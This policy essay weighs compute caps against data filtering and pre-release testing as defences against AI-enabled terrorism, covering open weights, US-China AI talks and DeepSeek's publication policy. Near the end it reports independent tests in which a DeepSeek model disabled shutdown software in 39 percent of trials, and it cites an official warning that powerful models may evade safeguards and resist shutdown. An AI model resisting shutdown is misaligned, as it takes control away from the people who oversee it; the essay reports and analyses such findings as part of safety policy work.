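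The terrorism argument supports a ban on publishing model weights nearly as well as it supports a ban on training. A terrorist gains nothing from a model that stays on a guarded server behind good filters. The danger rises sharply if the weights are published or stolen, and a training cap adds protection against theft and against developers who publish when they shouldn't. Barnett would monitor a dangerous model even if its developer kept it secret, but mainly because it might speed up AI research or escape control.

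That protection becomes more valuable as the number of capable developers grows. If ten companies could each build a dangerous model and each had a 5 percent chance of releasing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 percent. With two such companies, it would be about 10 percent. A rule on publication has to work at every capable developer, and falling costs keep increasing the number of developers.

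### A cap, data filtering and tests before release

A compute cap competes with two other upstream limits, data filtering and tests before release.

| | Compute cap | Data filtering | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New large models, whatever the danger | Models of any size, for hazards that developers know how to remove | Models of any size, for dangers that testers know how to find |
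| Durability | Shrinks as training becomes more efficient | Good against casual users, uncertain against skilled retraining | Lasts while the weights stay secret, ends for good on release |
| Verifiability | Large clusters are visible, but their work is hard to check | Requires access to the training data | A release is obvious, but a proper test beforehand is hard to prove |
| Cost to states | Very high | Low, except for some biologists | Moderate, and highest for countries that rely on open models |

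A cap has one clear advantage over filtering and testing: it doesn't require anyone to foresee what a larger model might do. But filtering and testing can cover a small DNA model or a distilled copy, which a cap misses. Testing can also catch a model that combines harmless pieces of knowledge in a dangerous way, if the testers try hard enough to elicit this. Filtering can't, because it controls which documents a model trains on, not what the model learns to do with them.

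Compute caps, data filtering and release decisions differ in how long they work. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP delays a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP by 2.6 years. The evidence that data filtering survives retraining comes from small models. Efficiency gains don't weaken a regulator's refusal to allow the release of a particular model, but another developer may later build an equally capable one and publish it. Nobody can undo a release that a regulator approved by mistake, so tests have to allow for what people might do to the model afterwards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

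*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what two governments that distrust each other could check about each other. Inspectors with access could start counting chips immediately. It is harder to prove that known chips are not being used in a large training run. One promising method lets chips communicate quickly within a group of perhaps 128 but only slowly with chips outside it, so they can still answer users' questions but can't join a large training run. Most other methods need years of development.

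Scher and Thiergart identify different problems with testing finished models. The inspecting side must know it has the model its rival will use, both sides must protect their secrets, and the test must measure something that matters. Secure hardware could help with the first two, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state.

These problems are smaller when the concern is open weights. A developer can't publish a model secretly, so every government can see a breach of a rule on publication and can test the model itself. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. But the assessment is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model came out on 16 June, which was too late to prevent its release. To be useful, a test would have to come before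 publication, which requires the cooperation of the developer or its government. Current arrangements are weakest here, since the White House's voluntary review doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Data filtering is the hardest of the three to check from outside. A government can test a published model with questions about pathogens, but poor answers could mean either that the developer filtered the information out of the training data or that it only trained the model not to reveal it. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would have access to training data, and that access could let them check filtering even without a cap on compute.

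A cap keeps larger models from hospitals, armies and software companies as well as from terrorists. Filtering training data costs little and removes only a narrow field of knowledge. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still sell access to it, so the country that trained it loses little, but countries that want to run their own models lose more. Those countries might accept a test with published criteria more readily than a rule that let Washington or Beijing decide case by case.

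### Which limits gain first from open weights

Publication lowers s, the share of the expected loss that downstream measures remove, and so leaves more loss that upstream limits could prevent. This strengthens the case for every kind of upstream limit. The choice among them depends on how much of the remaining loss each removes and what it costs.

In the earlier example, L = 100 and a cap removes 80 percent of the remaining loss at a cost of 20. Suppose a test before release would remove 50 percent at a cost of 5. These numbers, like the others, are invented.

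| Measure | Worth its cost once the remaining loss exceeds | Equivalent s |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 10 | Below 0.9 |
| Cap without a test | 25 | Below 0.75 |
| Cap in addition to a test | 50 | Below 0.5 |

As open models improve and s falls, the test becomes worthwhile before the cap does. A state that has adopted the test needs a much larger remaining loss to justify adding a cap, because the test has already removed half of what the cap would have prevented. If the cap removes only 30 percent, because biological models, distilled copies and existing weights escape it, it is never worth adding to the test in this example, even with no downstream measures.

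Different assumptions can favour the cap. If a test removed only 10 percent of the remaining loss, because developers evaded it or testers overlooked the danger, a cap would be worth adding once that loss exceeded about 28. States might also prefer a cap if they trusted inspectors to count chips but did not trust a rival's laboratory to report its test results. Both possibilities are realistic, given the state of testing for biological risks. But both concern how badly less burdensome upstream limits would work, and an advocate who relies on terrorism to justify a cap has to establish them separately, because they do not follow from the fact that published weights escape deployment safeguards.

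## What governments and developers have chosen to do

Governments' actions give some evidence of whether they think a compute cap is worthwhile. No government appears to have proposed one on grounds of terrorism. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and American officials expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models. Some Chinese developers had also begun to restrict what they publish.

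### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Later that year President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

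Terrorism was prominent when the United States and China took up AI again. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, TAG24 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors in particular. China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, but its spokesman spoke more generally about developing and governing AI. At least by the American account, a shared interest in keeping AI from terrorists helped get the two rivals talking.

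Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first US-China session on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Both men also handle the wider trade dispute, so they have the authority to make a deal, but a quarrel over chips could easily delay the safety talks. Sun Chenghao had suggested in May that the two sides discuss chips in separate meetings.

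Trump and Xi met again in Washington later in September and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A working channel could help the two governments after a terrorist attack, but it would not prevent the attacker from obtaining a model.

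On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned only the technology's risks and benefits. In a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before releasing a system.

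Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement limits how the two states use AI in war, but not how capable they make it.

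The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again within the trade framework. It is unclear whether it took place that day or what it covered.

All the steps from Geneva onwards involve talking, notifying or testing, and none limits what either country may train. They fit Kyle Chan's expectation that Washington and Beijing could cooperate against misuse while avoiding limits on their own capabilities. Terrorism also seems to have become less prominent. In May it was Bessent's chief example of the talks' purpose, but by November he was speaking mostly about tests, incident alerts and military decisions. Tests before release could still cover help with pathogens, so neither government has necessarily dropped the subject.

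### Domestic policy on open weights

At home, both governments have chosen guidance and voluntary checks for the most capable models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of models before release. The review does not cover open models, The Next Web reported, even though they are the only ones a developer can't withdraw if a test turns out to have missed something.

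Official support for open weights helps explain the omission. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi similarly told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The article suggests that limits may now be necessary.

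Each government therefore sees a national advantage in having other countries build on its open models. This gives it another reason to oppose any rule against publishing weights, even one that didn't restrict training.

China has gone further in describing the dangers. A national standards committee, TC260, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance for companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version, published in 2025, gave much more attention to open models and catastrophic risks than the first. It also observed that China hoped to make frontier models safer without heavy-handed regulation, and that this would require a good system of evaluations.

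Framework 3.0 followed in September 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, it contained the committee's first official warning that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The warning shows that Chinese officials take losing control of AI more seriously than before, but not that they have become more worried about terrorists. Until then, Chinese regulation had mostly dealt with online services for the public inside China, and a company that put model weights on a foreign website faced far fewer demands.

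### What export controls can reach

Governments already use export controls for missile parts and nerve-agent ingredients, and can also use them to try to keep terrorists from getting model weights that a company hasn't released. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the US export control list, which would have required a licence to send them to many countries. The listing could also have brought those weights within Resolution 1540's definition of "related materials". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to start complying.

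Even that rule exempted published weights, because American export regulations generally don't apply to software or technology made freely available to the public.

To control open weights, the United States would have to regulate their publication. A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court as a restriction on free speech, because some American courts have treated computer code as speech. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights. The rule would also bind only developers within American jurisdiction, and several of the leading open models come from China. The government could forbid American firms to host a Chinese model, but people elsewhere could still download it.

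Export controls work better on hardware. The United States limits which chips Chinese companies may buy, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted their access to advanced chips rented in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These limits may delay the next large Chinese open model, and they make it harder to run one at scale. But they target Chinese companies, and a terrorist group that wanted to run an existing model could look for a hosting firm that no rule covers.

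In effect, the US government already tries to limit training compute, though only China's. A mutual cap would differ mainly by limiting American companies too.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company and one of the best-known developers of open models, has set its own rules where governments have not restricted open weights. On 3 December 2026 it released a risk policy that sets out when it will publish the weights of future models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

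DeepSeek assesses a new model separately in each area and assigns it one of three levels. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the scheme, and the business magazine Inc. Russia gives more detail.

| Level | The model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard checks |
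| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | More analysis and mitigation, and approval by an internal ethics committee; a staged release is possible |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines |

A model that reaches L3 in even one area comes under the strictest condition. This matters because a model can be mediocre overall and still be unusually good at, say, chemistry. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities.

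DeepSeek decides whether to offer a model through its website and programming interface separately from whether to publish its weights. It could therefore sell access to a model whose weights it keeps, as American developers do. It also switches off its online service's protections when testing any model it may publish. Exame (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not withheld any specific model under the policy or given up publishing weights.

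The test without service filters is an improvement on testing the company's chatbot, but less demanding than OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. OpenAI also trained away the model's refusals and then trained it to be as good at biology as possible. A model that refuses dangerous questions only because of its training might pass a test without filters but fail once someone had altered it. How much protection DeepSeek's policy gives will depend on whether its testers also retrain the model in these ways.

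The levels have another weakness because they compare each model with others. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Suppose that DeepSeek matches Mythos 5's biological ability in April 2027, after the best closed models have moved ahead. The new DeepSeek model would fall under L2, and the ethics committee could approve its release without the evidence that L3 requires. The danger to the public would be the same as if DeepSeek had caught up sooner. Once the weights were out, any slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would count as L1. Wallace and colleagues warned of this kind of gradual escalation when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

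One practical advantage of comparing models is that a developer can measure roughly where its model stands among others, while nobody has a reliable test for the point at which a model becomes dangerous in biology. L3 also covers the case in which a compute cap looked most useful, a new model that could contribute to novel weapons. If DeepSeek built the first such model and followed its own policy strictly, it would keep the weights private, and users would still get the model's ordinary benefits through the online service.

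However, one careful company changes the overall risk only a little. In the earlier example of ten companies, each with a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model's weights in a given year, the chance of at least one release was about 40 percent. It would fall to about 37 percent if one of the ten never released such a model, and to about 26 percent if four never did. A plotter could also switch to another company's models. Inc. Russia observes that if DeepSeek closed its best models, customers who need to run a model on their own hardware could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot.

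### Less hacking ability from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Other Chinese companies have so far concentrated on limiting their models' hacking abilities. Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities before DeepSeek published its policy, according to Actualno. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro with the same aim.

These choices are evidence that commercial developers will give up some of a model's capability so that it is safer to publish, but they are much weaker evidence that developers are concerned about biological terrorism. Hacking tools are an immediate threat to businesses, including a developer's own customers, and Bessent has publicly blamed Chinese models for AI-assisted attacks. A company that hopes to sell abroad therefore has good commercial reasons to respond. DeepSeek's policy may also have a commercial motive as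 well as a safety one, because keeping the best weights private would make corporate customers more dependent on its paid service.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

Under its policy, DeepSeek sets the red lines, tests the model, judges how close the model is to them and keeps the records. The company says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. No law obliges it to follow the policy, and it could change the red lines if a competitor gained ground by publishing more freely. The policy is better than nothing, but a rival government would be unwise to treat it as a guarantee.

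Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documents released with DeepSeek's V3.2 model in December 2025 did not mention any safety tests before release. The company may have done some privately. A few months earlier, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek ran internal evaluations of severe risks without publishing them. The new policy may therefore mostly put existing practice into writing.

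Public testing is rare across the industry. Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models. Many of the rest were probably small models or minor versions, for which a full set of tests might be excessive, so the figure somewhat overstates the gap.

Outside groups can test a model without the developer's help, but usually only after release. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the public interface, without special access or funding from the company. The model behaved better than earlier versions in several tests, but after being warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of trials, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows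 safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The rate fell to 2 percent when testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

Fangcun was looking for behaviour that could escape human control, so its results do not directly concern weapons. But they show that a Chinese group can publish awkward findings about a prominent Chinese model. A similar group with pre-release access, and a government prepared to act on its findings, would provide much of what DeepSeek's policy lacks.

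### Two explanations for the absence of a cap

States may have avoided capping compute because they believe less burdensome measures are enough, or because they value the most capable models so highly that they would refuse a cap whatever terrorists could do with AI. The record fits both explanations to some extent, though for the United States it fits the second better.

American leaders talk about AI mainly as a contest. The administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and after the Shenzhen summit Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In terms of the earlier model, he set K, the cost of a cap, very high.

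Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said that AI-based attacks came from them. He concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, whereas an advocate of a cap would conclude from the same threat that nobody should train the next model.

Policy on chips is better evidence of a government's priorities than remarks to reporters. The United States restricts China's computing power even though this costs American companies some chip sales. So its government doesn't object to limits on compute as such, and it accepts those losses when the limits fall on a rival. That suggests it cares a good deal about its relative position.

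Governments that believed cheaper measures were enough would probably also adopt them, but they have done so unevenly. In the United States, screening of DNA orders was still voluntary at the start of 2026, and the review of new models is voluntary too. American officials may think that companies' own safeguards are enough, but they have done little to make sure of it.

China's conduct is harder to interpret. Chinese officials have expressed more concern about open models in their guidance, though Xi still encourages them, and developers have started to limit particular abilities. China seems to expect narrow measures to be enough. But its leaders also have other reasons to dislike a cap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the training compute that the two treaty drafts would allow, so a cap at that level would stop China's leading developers as well as America's.

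In the earlier model, a state gains from a cap if c(1 − s)L is greater than K. A government that declines a cap shows at most that it believes this condition is not met, and it could believe that for several reasons. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones.

| What the government believes | L | s | c | K | Loss a cap would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work well | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 |
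| A serious attack is very unlikely | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 |
| Dangerous models would slip under a cap | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 14 |
| Larger models are extremely valuable | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 200 | 56 |

All four governments refuse the cap because, in each row, it costs more than the loss it would prevent. The first government is the one described in the case against a cap. The second would also see little point in expensive safeguards, and may be closer to how some governments actually behave.

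These governments would react differently if conditions changed. If better open models reduced s to 0.3 for the first government, a cap would prevent a loss of 56 at a cost of 20. That government should then change its mind, while the fourth would still refuse. How states respond as open models improve is therefore a better test than their refusal so far. The United States has responded to Chinese open models by tightening chip controls and trying to stay ahead, much like the government in the fourth row. But that evidence mostly concerns hacking, and a government might react differently to a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

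Short of a catastrophe, outside observers also cannot distinguish a state that would refuse a cap "whatever the danger" from one that would accept it only if the danger were very high. Even the fourth government would accept a cap if L rose above about 357, three and a half times its present level.

If Washington or Beijing offered a cap with inspections and the other refused, that would be much stronger evidence of what each wants than the absence of a proposal is. A government might privately favour a mutual cap but keep quiet because it expects the other side to cheat, or because inspectors can't yet verify what known chips are doing. Chan has warned that distrust could hinder even limited exchanges of technical information.

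Public statements on AI regulation conflict. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders as far apart. Both men were also speaking to domestic audiences as well as to each other, so the concrete steps their governments take deserve more weight than their statements.

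### Why some people want to slow development

People who called for a slowdown in 2026 were mostly worried about dangers other than terrorist weapons. MIRI's main fear was still loss of control. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", but did not call for a limit on compute in the passages VOA quotes.

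Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, drew a stronger conclusion from Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. This is one legislator's demand, and the current president takes nearly the opposite view.
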